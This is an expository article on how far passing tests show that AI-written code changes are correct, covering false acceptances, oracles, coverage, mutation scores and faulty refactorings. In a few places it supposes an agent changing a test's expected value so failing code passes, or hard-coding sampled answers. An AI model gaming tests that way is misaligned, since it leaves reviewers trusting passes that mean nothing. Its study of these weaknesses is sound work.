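# Test suite strength and independent acceptance checks for automated code changes

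## What a passing test suite shows about a code change

An automated code change is an edit that one program makes to another. Research tools generated small bug fixes before language models could write usable code. AI models now also restructure code, add features and port whole programs from one programming language to another. Such a change is usually accepted if it passes every test in a test suite, a set of checks that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do.

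Test suites now check a lot of AI-generated code. In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, collects figures from other firms and cautions that they do not all measure the same thing. Human reviewers could catch some of what tests miss, but *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of pull requests (proposed changes awaiting a decision on merging) from AI coding agents have no record of human review.

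*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, from the language Zig to the language Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, whose model Claude did the port. Other instances of Claude reviewed the code along the way, and Sumner merged it as a single change in May 2026, once the whole existing test suite passed on all six platforms. On one Linux platform, that suite has 60,624 tests, which execute nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The passing suite still missed 19 known regressions that the port introduced, a low count for half a million lines, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For instance, Zig runs the argument of an `assert` in every build, while Rust drops the argument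 of a `debug_assert!` from release builds, so any step inside it is missing from the version that users get.

### A two-test suite

A much smaller program is enough to see how that happens. A shop has this requirement: "orders of 50 or more ship free; members always ship free; otherwise the fee is 5". The sentence is a specification, a description of what the program should do that exists apart from the code. The function that implements it is short:

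```
def fee(member, total):
    if member or total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The suite has two tests, both for buyers who are not members. One checks that a total of 60 gives 0, and the other checks that a total of 20 gives 5.

Each test combines an input (in larger programs, often a sequence of actions) with an oracle, which is a rule for judging the result. Here the oracle is an expected value, 0 in one test and 5 in the other. A regression test checks that existing behaviour has not changed. An acceptance test is one whose result determines whether a change goes into use. One test can do both jobs, and usually does when somebody refactors code, which means changing its structure while keeping its behaviour. However, as Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, leaving the program untouched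 may preserve its behaviour perfectly and still fail to do what the refactoring was for.

Suppose an AI agent tidies up the function and writes `total > 50` where the original had `total >= 50`. Both tests pass, but a non-member who spends exactly 50 now pays 5 for shipping that should be free.

This rewrite is one of many functions that pass both tests. A function that ships free from a whole-number threshold *k* upwards passes for any *k* from 21 to 60, which gives forty functions. Neither test involves a member, so each function also passes without its membership clause. That brings the total to eighty, of which one is correct.

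In general, let $P(T)$ be the set of programs that pass every test in a suite $T$, and $C$ the set of correct programs. If all the expected results are right, every correct program passes, so $C \subseteq P(T)$. A program that passes is in $P(T)$ but may not be in $C$. The programs in $P(T) \setminus C$ are false acceptances, which are wrong changes that pass. A false rejection is a correct change that fails, and it happens only if there is a defect in the tests or in the environment that runs them. If a tester misreads the requirement as "more than 50" and writes a test for a non-member's total of 50 with 5 as the expected result, the correct function fails and the faulty rewrite passes.

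Adding a test can only remove programs from $P(T)$, and it may remove none. A thousand more tests with non-members' totals below 20 or above 60 would remove none of the eighty functions. For this reason, *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls the number of tests a poor measure of assurance and judges a test by the plausible faults it can distinguish from correct code. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) examined rules for choosing among many AI-written programs by their results on AI-written tests. On one benchmark, correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on every test. In those cases, no selection rule that relies only on those tests can separate them.

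Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, define the same two errors for a single test, which can pass on a version where it should fail or fail where it should pass. As an example of the second error, they describe a function that cannot handle missing values and a test that fails whenever a caller passes the function one. The test is sound until a later change lets the function handle missing values, after which the test blocks correct code. Engineers notice this kind of error because someone has to investigate each failure. False acceptances are harder to count, since counting them all would require knowing the right behaviour completely. A team can only estimate them from faults that later surface in use or from a mutation score, the share of small deliberate faults that the suite detects.

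Estimates of how often wrong code passes its tests differ widely. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) had AI agents search for errors in 20,375 solutions to programming problems that the official test suites had accepted. One agent found 589 wrong programs (2.9%), and five agents together found 906 (4.4%). Both figures are minimums, since the agents may have missed some. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied two tools that repair bugs by trying large numbers of small edits. Among the edits that passed all tests, wrong ones typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP the ratio was only tens to one, which Long and Rinard attribute to a suite with ten times as many test cases as any other in their sample.

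Part of the gap between these studies comes from differences in how many of the incoming changes are correct. A suite might reject 80% of wrong changes and accept every correct one. If 90% of the incoming changes are correct, about 98% of the accepted ones will be correct. If only 10% are correct, that figure falls to about 36%. Even on identical tests, a pass is therefore stronger evidence for a change from a careful code writer than for one from a tool that tries thousands of edits.

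### Where the expected result comes from

So far, this section has assumed that the expected results are available. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether an output is correct. The correct shipping fee is easy to work out, but the right output for a route planner or a compiler is hard to write down in advance, and a person or a tool has to supply it.

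A test's expected value can come from the requirement, the old program or the new code. For a non-member with a total of 50, the required result is 0 and the old function returns 0, but the rewritten function returns 5. If a tool records 5 as the expected value, the faulty rewrite passes the resulting test and the original fails it.

The requirement is the only one of these that does not depend on code, but it is often vague. For example, "orders of 50 or more" could refer to the total before or after a discount, and two engineers may read it differently. Harman and colleagues accept this, and their definitions assume that the people concerned have agreed on what each test should do.

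The old program can supply the expected output for every input, including those with discounts, with almost no extra work. This suits refactorings and ports, which are meant to preserve behavior. Willison (2026) quotes an account of an AI-assisted port of the JavaScript engine in the Ladybird browser, which produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The new code had to reproduce the old output byte for byte. However, this method also turns old bugs into expected results. If the shop's original function had charged members by mistake, a test that copied its output would pass only if the new code made the same mistake. The old program also can't supply expected output for a new feature.

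Mughal and Bilal explain that an expected result taken from the new code can catch later changes to that code but cannot expose a bug already in it. They distinguish four other sources: a separate implementation of the same function, criteria that a person supplies for the particular case, an AI model's own knowledge, and general signs of trouble such as a crash. Just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, all on oracles that involve language models, use methods that work without a specification. These methods can therefore be used on undocumented code, but they leave less to cite when someone disputes the verdict.

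An oracle with a sound source can still miss bugs if its comparison is too loose. In an example from Harman and colleagues, a newly created product should have an empty list of suppliers, and the test checks this with Python's `not` operator. That operator returns true for both an empty list and a missing value, so the test also passes if a bug leaves the product with no list.

### Putting a number on a clean run

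Under strict conditions, a run without failures does support a numerical claim. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $p$ of the inputs it meets in real use, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently at random from that same use. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3,$$

and since $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$, the solution is $p \approx 3/n$. A program with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once with a probability above 95%. After $n$ clean tests, then, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is the "rule of three", which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, apply it to software.

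For $n = 300$ the bound is 1%. If the shop draws 300 real orders at random, works out each fee from the requirement, and finds that the rewrite gets all of them right, it can claim with 95% confidence that the rewrite misprices fewer than one order in a hundred. The rewrite could still be wrong. Suppose it misprices only orders from non-members who spend exactly 50, and these make up one order in 500. The true failure rate is then 0.2%, and the chance that 300 random orders include no such case is $0.998^{300}$, about 55%.

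Showing that a failure rate is very small takes a very large number of test runs. Ray and Thakkar calculate that a bound of one failure in a billion needs three billion runs without a failure. They reduce this number by proving most of the input range correct through logical analysis and sampling only from the remainder. If one input in a thousand falls in the remainder, three million runs are enough.

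The bound does not apply to most test suites, whatever their size. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states the condition that the probability of generating a given test case must equal the probability of that case in real operation. The tests of 60 and 20 were not chosen that way. Three hundred hand-written tests with totals safely away from the threshold would all pass on the faulty rewrite and give no information about orders of exactly 50. Picking tests by hand can still find faults sooner. A tester who knows that mistakes gather at boundaries will try 50 early and find the fault at once, where random sampling would need 500 orders on average, but tests picked this way give no figure for the faults that remain.

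Tests that the code writer has worked against fall short for a different reason, even if they began as a random sample. The calculation uses the probability that a bad program passes by luck, which matters little once somebody has edited the program until it passes. At the extreme, a function could store the 300 sampled orders with their fees in a table, return 5 for everything else, and pass every test. Selecting among programs has a similar effect, even when none of them was edited to fit the tests. A program with a 2% failure rate passes 300 random tests only about 0.2% of the time, but among a thousand such programs with independent faults, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. Anyone who keeps that one and applies the rule will conclude that its failure rate is below 1%, when it is actually 2%. A new random sample, drawn after the code is final, makes the bound valid again.

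Bun's 1.4 million checks can't be used to estimate how often the port would fail in real use, because they are not a random sample of that use and the agents revised the port until it passed them. Dividing 3 by 1.4 million would therefore give a meaningless figure of about two failures per million uses.

### Strength and authorship

Anyone who relies on a pass needs to know whether the suite is strong enough and who wrote it. Strength depends on how many wrong programs are left in $P(T)$. It also matters who chose the inputs and expected results, and whether they had an interest in the outcome. Liang and colleagues recommend separately recording who proposes the input, who determines the expected output and what validates that expectation, because a label such as "LLM-generated test" doesn't show any of this.

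The strength of a test suite and its independence from the agent being tested are separate properties. If an independent tester writes only the tests for 60 and 20, the faulty rewrite will still pass. A suite that includes a test at exactly 50 gives no protection if the agent whose code fails that test is allowed to change the expected value from 0 to 5.

Agents write many tests. They run builds and tests in a loop until they consider a task complete. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison in which 42.9% of 6,582 pull requests with agent involvement included tests, compared with 40.0% of 3,122 pull requests without it. Bun's test suite, however, predated the port, and the agents didn't skip or delete any of its tests, so Bun's 19 regressions point to weaknesses in the suite itself.

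## How the strength of a test suite is measured

Eighty functions pass the two shipping tests, and they are easy to count because the program is small. Nobody can list all the wrong versions of a large program that would pass its suite, so developers measure strength indirectly, most often by coverage or the mutation score. Either can serve as an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a suite is strong enough, such as "the tests must run 80% of the lines".

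### Coverage

Line coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run at least once during the tests. Researchers often count statements instead, which usually gives a similar figure. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, is the share of possible outcomes at the program's decision points, such as the two outcomes of an `if`, that occur during the tests. In the shipping function, the test with a total of 60 runs the `if` line and `return 0`, and the test with a total of 20 runs the `if` line and `return 5`. Together they run all three lines of the body and take both branches, so the suite has full line and branch coverage. The rewrite that charges a non-member for an order of exactly 50 still passes the suite.

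Both measures depend only on which code the tests ran, not on what they checked. If somebody deleted the expected values from the two tests, coverage would stay at 100%, but the tests could then fail only if the program crashed.

*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, includes a realistic example of weak tests. OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that applies rules to incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document archive. The tests used messages the program had already seen, so the function was supposed to do nothing. They checked that it returned 0 and that two messages remained in the mailbox. They would also pass if the function's entire body were `return 0`, which is the fault the benchmark introduces to evaluate the tests. The reference tests fail on that version because they use messages that the function must mark as read, move or delete.

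One stricter kind of coverage, modified condition coverage, requires a test for every combination of the conditions inside a decision, so $n$ conditions need $2^n$ tests. The shipping decision has two conditions and needs four tests. Adding tests for a member with a total of 60 and a member with a total of 20 completes the set. The faulty rewrite passes all four because none of the totals is 50.

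### What coverage predicts

A test suite cannot find a fault in a line it never runs, so low coverage is a clear warning. High coverage is harder to interpret. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied the test suites of five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines. From each suite they drew 1,000 random subsets of each size (3 tests, 10, 30, 100 and so on, up to 3,000 where the program had enough tests). For each of the 31,000 subsets, they measured the coverage and the share of small deliberate faults that the subset detected.

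Larger subsets of a test suite run more code and detect more faults, so coverage and fault detection would rise together even if coverage contributed nothing. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore compared subsets of all sizes together, then compared only subsets of the same size. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when the subset with higher coverage always detects more faults and 0 when there is no relation. With sizes mixed, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Within a single size it was always lower, and typically low to moderate. It fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for Joda Time, a date library, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did.

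Some of the remaining correlation comes from counting all faults, including those in code the subset never ran. A subset that runs more code reaches more faults, so it tends to detect more of the total even if its checks are poor. When Inozemtseva and Holmes counted only the faults in code that the subset ran, the correlation among subsets of the same size was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, it was negative (−0.35) even when subsets of different sizes were analyzed together, so subsets with higher coverage tended to catch a smaller share of the faults they reached. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but unsuitable as a quality target.

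At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014) reported nearly the opposite in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*. They compared the suites of many open-source projects and found that statement coverage best predicted how many deliberate faults a suite detects. Adding suite size did not improve the model. Their design fits the situation of a developer who has one suite and wants to know if it is any good, whereas only researchers make random subsets of a single suite.

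Holmes and Gopinath later worked on the disagreement together in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not hold size fixed in this way. Developers write tests to exercise some behaviour, not to reach a certain number, and the suite grows as a result. Coverage and size therefore increase together, and fixing one necessarily weakens whatever correlation the other has with fault detection.

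Chen and colleagues experimented with 231 real bugs from Java programs. For each bug, they built suites from the developers' tests in two ways, adding a test only if it raised coverage or only if it detected another deliberate fault, and compared these with random suites of the same size. Both methods beat random selection. Choosing by coverage was at least as good as choosing by deliberate faults until there was no more coverage to gain, and using coverage first and deliberate faults afterwards worked best overall. They also shrank existing suites. Keeping only enough tests to preserve coverage greatly reduced bug detection, but most suites that kept enough tests to detect the same deliberate faults still caught the bug.

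Coverage is easy to measure and helps show where to add the next test, but it stops helping once the tests have run every line. The shipping suite reached that point after two tests.

### Mutation analysis

In mutation analysis, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and deliberately puts one small fault in each. Typical edits swap one operator for another, change a constant, alter a condition or delete a statement. The tool first confirms that the test suite passes on the original program and then runs it on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has killed that mutant; otherwise, the mutant has survived.

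Some edits leave the program's behaviour unchanged. These mutants are equivalent to the original, no test can kill them, and somebody has to set them aside. With $M$ mutants, of which $E$ are equivalent and $K$ are killed,

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{K}{M - E}.$$

Here are six mutants of the shipping function, with the fee that each returns in the two tests:

| Change | Non-member, 60 (expected 0) | Non-member, 20 (expected 5) | Result |
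|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | 0 | 5 | survives |
| `50` becomes `51` | 0 | 5 | survives |
| `member or` disappears | 0 | 5 | survives |
| `or` becomes `and` | 5 | 5 | killed |
| `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 1 | 5 | killed |
| `return 5` becomes `return 6` | 0 | 6 | killed |

None of the six mutants is equivalent to the original code, since each gives a wrong fee for some order. The suite has full line and branch coverage, but its mutation score is 3/6, or 50%. The first surviving mutant is the AI agent's faulty rewrite.

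Each surviving mutant points to a missing test. A non-member with a total of 50 should pay 0, but the first two mutants charge 5, so a test of this case kills both. A member with a total of 20 should also pay 0, but the mutant without the membership condition charges 5, so a second test kills it. With these two tests added, the suite kills all six mutants. Mutants can also guide an AI model that writes tests, as in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025).

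Wrong programs can still pass a test suite that scores 100%. Thirty of the eighty functions pass all four tests: those with the membership condition and a whole-number threshold from 21 to 50. If the tool had also changed 50 to 49, that seventh mutant would have survived, and the score would have been 6/7, about 86%. A fifth test, for a non-member with a total of 49, would kill that mutant, and only the correct function would pass all five tests. A mutation score therefore depends on which edits the tool makes.

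A mutation score also depends on its denominator. Some researchers include mutants in code that no test runs, and others leave them out. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports scores for the same tests of 26.09% with those mutants and 41.38% without them. Scores from two studies are comparable only if they use the same kind of denominator.

### Mutants and real faults

Killing mutants is useful only if it helps developers catch real bugs. Mutation testing assumes that programmers make small mistakes, so a wrong program is usually a slight variation on the right one. It also assumes that tests which catch small faults catch larger ones too, which is called the coupling effect. Real bugs often span several lines, so mutation testing relies heavily on the coupling effect.

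Andrews (2005) found early evidence that mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The 38 real faults all came from a single C program of about 5,000 lines. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and 230,000 mutants. For each bug, they built pairs of test suites that differed only in the test that exposed the bug. If adding that test also killed mutants that had previously survived, they counted the bug as coupled to mutants.

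The existing kinds of edit produced mutants linked to 73% of the bugs. Another 10% would have needed a new or stronger kind of edit. The remaining 17% are out of the method's reach, at least in these programs, because better edits would not produce mutants linked to them. Even so, the number of mutants that a suite killed tracked its detection of real bugs more closely than statement coverage did.

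Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that Just and colleagues had ignored suite size. When they held size fixed, they found only weak correlations between mutation score and the detection of real bugs. Fewer than 1% of their mutants behaved like the bugs in question, so most of the score was irrelevant to any particular bug. However, the suites with the highest scores caught significantly more real bugs than random suites of the same size.

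Chen and colleagues think the weak correlations are largely a product of the statistics. A suite either catches a given bug or misses it. Suppose a pool holds $N$ tests, $B$ of which expose the bug. A random suite of $n$ tests catches it with probability

$$p = 1 - \binom{N-B}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n} \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{B}.$$

Of 6,068 tests for the Closure compiler, 23 expose one particular bug. A suite made of a random tenth of those tests has a chance of about $1 - 0.9^{23}$, or 91%, of catching it. Since about nine in ten such suites have the same outcome, there is little variation for the mutation score to explain. Chen and colleagues calculate that even the strongest possible relationship between mutation score and bug detection would give a correlation of at most 0.56 here. This limit applies to yes-or-no outcomes, so it weakens the findings of Papadakis and colleagues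 more than those of Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated coverage with the share of mutants detected.

Neither side disputes that raising a suite's score helps it find more bugs. A difference of a few points between two suites with middling scores probably means very little.

### When the code comes from an AI model

All of these bugs came from human developers. An AI model may misread a task and write tidy code that differs from the right program by more than a small change. Slides for *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that strengthens benchmark tests, classify the errors in wrong AI-written patches that had passed the original tests as 46% logic errors, 29% incomplete fixes, 13% type mismatches and 12% boundary errors, the kind imitated by replacing `>=` with `>`. Because these errors all got past the tests, the figures may understate how common small slips are in AI code generally.

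Some of the mistakes AI agents make are small. The `debug_assert!` mistake in the Bun port, for example, amounts to deleting a statement, which is a standard mutation. The first assumption therefore holds for some AI-written code but fails for much of it.

The coupling effect could still hold when the first assumption fails. If a model's code gives members free shipping only on orders of 50 or more, the test with a member's total of 20 catches the mistake, and a simple mutant was enough to prompt that test. Other misreadings have no mutant that prompts a test to catch them. For example, if "orders of 50 or more" means the total before a discount, and the model's code subtracts the discount first, none of the six mutants requires a test with a discounted order.

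Student programs may be the nearest human comparison to AI-written code, since students also write code from a task description. *On the use of mutation analysis for evaluating student test suite quality* concludes that mutants are a reasonably good stand-in for students' faults. Reproducing a handful of the faults would have required stronger edits, or edits to a program structured differently from the instructor's. Misreading the task could plausibly cause more faults of that last kind. A direct check of whether mutants can stand in for faults in AI code would repeat Just and colleagues' experiment with wrong AI patches in place of developers' bugs.

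Another approach is to build mutants that resemble AI errors. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such mutants to measure test suites that AI models write. It starts from 800 real software issues, each with a correct fix and tests. To make each mutant, an AI agent altered a correct fix, following one of five patterns drawn from common model errors. Each mutant had to compile and fail at least one test that the correct fix passes and the original buggy code fails. Sun and colleagues then had a model write ten test suites per issue and kept the mutants that passed the most suites, which left 2,636.

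Seven models wrote test suites for the 500 Python issues. On average, their suites detected 71.04% of the mutants made by conventional rules, such as swapping operators, but only 39.81% of the agent-made mutants. A suite can therefore score well on conventional mutants and still miss many of the agent-made ones. Six of the seven models scored between 72% and 76% on the conventional mutants, but the agent-made mutants showed larger differences, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 detecting 63.70% and Qwen3-Coder 33.33%.

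Sun and colleagues selected mutants for their ability to pass AI-written suites, so some of the drop from 71% to 40% results from that selection. Their formula for detection also doesn't require a suite to accept the correct fix, so a suite that rejected everything would count as detecting every mutant. They separately report how often suites fail on the original bug and pass on the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5's suites did so for only 29.80% of issues, or 40.40% with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

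*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second problem by discarding every test that fails on the correct program before computing the score. It also evaluates much newer models. Agents received detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications, without the code, and wrote a full test suite for each. Each mutant breaks one requirement of the specification. Claude Opus 5's suites killed 55.5% of the mutants and GPT-6 Astra's killed 50.1%, although about 95% of their tests were valid. When the same two agents wrote the applications, their programs passed about 92% of the reference tests.

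GPT-5.6 Sol killed 37.7% of mutants from the specification alone and 38.1% when it could also run the correct program, so unclear specifications don't explain the low scores. Many suites were too small or left out combinations of inputs, and some had weak oracles. In one of these, the program should write a completion script for the Elvish shell, but the mutant writes one for Zsh. Opus 5's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned the right commands, so the mutant survived. Egashira and colleagues favoured mutants that very few reference tests kill, and acknowledge that real faults may be distributed differently.

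*LoLBench* (2026) imitates misreadings most directly. An AI model changes a section of a feature's written proposal, then alters the correct code to match the changed text. The benchmark's original tests killed 61.08% of 1,688 such mutants, and a strengthened set killed 95.97%.

### Costs and blind spots

Equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program and so cannot be detected by any test, are a long-standing problem in mutation analysis. For example, suppose a loop adds 1 to a counter, starting from 0, and stops when the counter equals 10. Changing "equals 10" to "is at least 10" makes no difference, because the loop still stops when the counter reaches 10. No algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant, and checking by hand is slow and error-prone. Inozemtseva and Holmes treated any mutant that a program's full suite missed as equivalent, which removed between 0.4%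 and 35% of mutants depending on the program. This is tolerable for comparing subsets of a suite, but it gives the full suite a perfect score by definition. In the shipping example, this method would discard the three surviving mutants and raise the two-test suite's score from 50% to 100%.

AI models can write more varied mutants than fixed rules can, but some of their mutants duplicate one another, fail to compile or bear little resemblance to real bugs. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes these problems and proposes a method that reduces them.

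The other main drawback is running time. In Inozemtseva and Holmes's study, the Closure compiler had 30,779 mutants and 7,947 tests, so running every test on every mutant would take about 245 million test runs. If the whole suite took one minute, a single machine would need about three weeks. Tools can save much of this time by running only the tests that reach the altered line and stopping at the first failure, or by testing only a sample of the mutants.

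More computing power does nothing about behaviour that the code omits. Suppose the programmer forgot about members altogether:

```
def fee(member, total):
    if total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

Three tests for non-members, with totals of 60, 50 and 20, reach full line and branch coverage. They also kill all four mutants that the earlier edits produce here: the two changes to the threshold and the two changed return values. The mutation score is 100%, even though the code wrongly charges members for shipping on every order below 50. The code has no membership condition to remove, so every mutant can be killed without a test for a member.

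A mutant of the requirement would expose the gap. Deleting "members always ship free" from the requirement and changing a correct program to match produces this same faulty function, which passes all three tests. *LoLBench* and *TestSuiteBench* can make such mutants because they start from a correct program. A team that is still writing its program can ask, for each clause of the requirement, which test would fail if the code ignored it.

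## How existing tests miss changed behaviour in refactored code

A refactoring request usually comes without a requirement that developers can check the test suite against clause by clause. Requests like "split this function in two" or "make this faster" describe the change wanted, and the only instruction about behaviour is that it should stay the same. Often the existing tests are the only written record of that behaviour.

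A bug fix is easier to judge than a refactoring, because at least one test should fail before the fix and pass after it. Before a refactoring, all the tests already pass, and the best possible result is that they still do. Researchers also often rely on passing tests to judge whether refactored code behaves the same. In *From Human to Machine Refactoring*, Midolo, Tramontana and Di Penta (2026) had GPT-4o mini refactor 100 Python classes ten times each. They counted any failing test as a change in behaviour and concluded that the model generally preserves behaviour. The reliability of that conclusion depends on how well the test suites that came with the classes detect such changes.

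### How a change gets past the tests

The simplest case is a change to code that no test runs. Rachatasumrit and Kim (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation into the Impact of Refactoring on Regression Testing*, measured how common this was in the Java projects JMeter, XMLSecurity and Ant. They used one tool to find refactorings between successive releases, checked its findings by hand, and used a second tool to trace what the regression tests exercised. The tests exercised only 160 of 738 refactored methods and fields, or 22%. The share for changed code in general was similar, at 20%. It was below 10% both for replacing a bare number with a named constant and for replacing a method call with the method's body. These edits rarely affect a public interface, which may be why developers hadn't written tests for them. Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, report that tests which exercise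 the changed code are still often unavailable. One difficulty is that a changed function may be private, so a test can reach it only through a public function that eventually calls it.

A test can also run the changed code without checking what changed. Suppose a program takes the last refund off a list and treats negative amounts as zero:

```
def at_least_zero(x):
    return x if x > 0 else 0

amount = at_least_zero(refunds.pop())
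```

An agent removes the helper function and puts its body in place of the call:

```
amount = refunds.pop() if refunds.pop() > 0 else 0
```

If a test starts with two refunds of 5, `amount` is 5 in both versions, but the original removes one refund from the list and the new code removes two. The test fails only if it also checks what is left on the list. *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this hazard and the usual remedy, storing the argument in a local variable first.

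Zheng and colleagues also wrote six faulty refactorings for their experiments that compile and look plausible. In a similar example, the faulty code replaces `next_back()`, which takes one step backwards through a collection, with `nth_back(1)`, which skips an element. On a graph with four edges, the first backward step then returns edge 2 instead of edge 3. A test suite that only iterates forwards through the edges would still pass.

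Some changes affect only inputs that nobody thought to test, like the shipping order of exactly 50. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports less obvious examples from AI agents moving 20 open-source projects to a new language, framework, platform or build tool. ChartMuseum, a server that stores software packages, reads an upload's type from a request header, which it cuts off at the first space or semicolon. One agent's version cut the header off only at a semicolon, so a request with an extra space went to the wrong upload handler. The go-yaml library accepts a comma as the decimal separator in a timestamp, but a version in the Zig language read such timestamps as ordinary strings.

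Other changes escape because the oracle compares the wrong thing, or too little. There are several kinds:

- **Exceptions.** Hu and colleagues count two versions as different if only one of them raises an error, or if they raise different types of error. A test that never triggers the error can't detect either difference. Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson (2026), in *REFINE*, therefore check AI-refactored Java code for empty `catch` blocks, which silently discard errors.
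- **Ordering.** A developer of jsoup, an HTML library, changed the return type of a method that lists an element's earlier siblings. The list then came back in order of distance from the element, not in document order. A test caught this because it checked which sibling came first. It would have passed if it had checked only how many there were.
- **Timing.** Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierRefactor*, asked AI agents to make programs faster without changing their behaviour. In 208 of 1,080 runs (19.3%), the new code passed every functional check but was slower than the original. In Rust, moving code can also change when a program releases a lock that other parts of it are waiting for.
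- **Side effects.** After a certain sequence of operations, the database SQLite deletes two temporary files. One agent's port deleted only one of them. A test that compared only query results would have passed.

### Human refactorings

Rachatasumrit and Kim also looked at tests that passed on one release and failed on the next. Of 80 such tests, 39 exercised refactored code, but the refactoring did not necessarily cause those failures. In one JMeter test, the fault occurred before the program reached the refactored method. Many of the refactorings were also mixed with deliberate changes in behaviour, and the two were hard to separate because the study compared whole releases.

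In 2021, Kashiwa, Shimizu and colleagues repeated the investigation with individual commits from eight Java projects (*Does Refactoring Break Tests and to What Extent?*). They ran the old tests on the new code, kept only the tests affected by a single refactoring, and inspected every break by hand. Of 5,478 test methods, 132 no longer compiled and only 3 failed, including the jsoup test.

Three failures could mean that refactorings rarely change behaviour or that the tests rarely detect the changes. The developers had probably also run the tests before committing and fixed most of the faults that the tests could catch. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Regression Test Suites for Extract Method Validation* (Gomes, Cordeiro and Alves, 2022) avoids this problem by planting known faults in refactorings that move a piece of code into a new method. Suites written by people detected 61.9% of the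 faults, while suites generated automatically by EvoSuite and Randoop detected 55.8% and 46.7%.

### Refactorings by language models

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, measured how many faults in AI refactorings get past existing tests. They took 364 Python programs from three standard benchmarks and asked six models to make each one faster and, separately, simpler, which gave 4,368 refactorings. In both cases, they told the model to return the code unchanged if it couldn't change it safely.

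Dristi and Dwyer then ran each refactoring and its original on the same automatically generated inputs, 2,000 for a single function and 1,000 for a whole program. They classified a refactoring as not equivalent if any output differed. They excluded refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, leaving 3,538. The share of these that was not equivalent ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for Codestral, with CodeLlama, StarChat2, Qwen-2.5 and Olmo-3 in between. Simplifying code and speeding it up each changed its behaviour roughly 26% of the time.

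Finally, they ran the benchmarks' own tests on the refactorings that were not equivalent:

| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Refactorings analysed | Not equivalent | Of those, passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |

In total, 202 of 933 faulty refactorings (about 22%) passed the existing tests. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP but did no better at catching them. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of its tests repeat one another. Another possible reason is that APPS consists of whole programs, which have more behaviour to test than the short functions in MBPP. The differences between the three rates are too small to rank the benchmarks.

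The 22% is a share of the faulty refactorings. Liang and colleagues warn against reading it as a share of all refactorings, and against applying the results to the 830 refactorings that Dristi and Dwyer left out. Somebody deciding whether to accept a change needs to know the share of passing refactorings that are faulty. If all 2,605 refactorings that matched the original also passed the tests, that share is 202 out of 2,807, or about 7%.

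These figures probably understate the problem, because a few thousand inputs can miss a rare difference and the method compares only outputs. *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) describes a later tool from the same researchers that compares return values and printed output. It does not yet cover changes to files or global state, so it could miss the SQLite port's leftover file.

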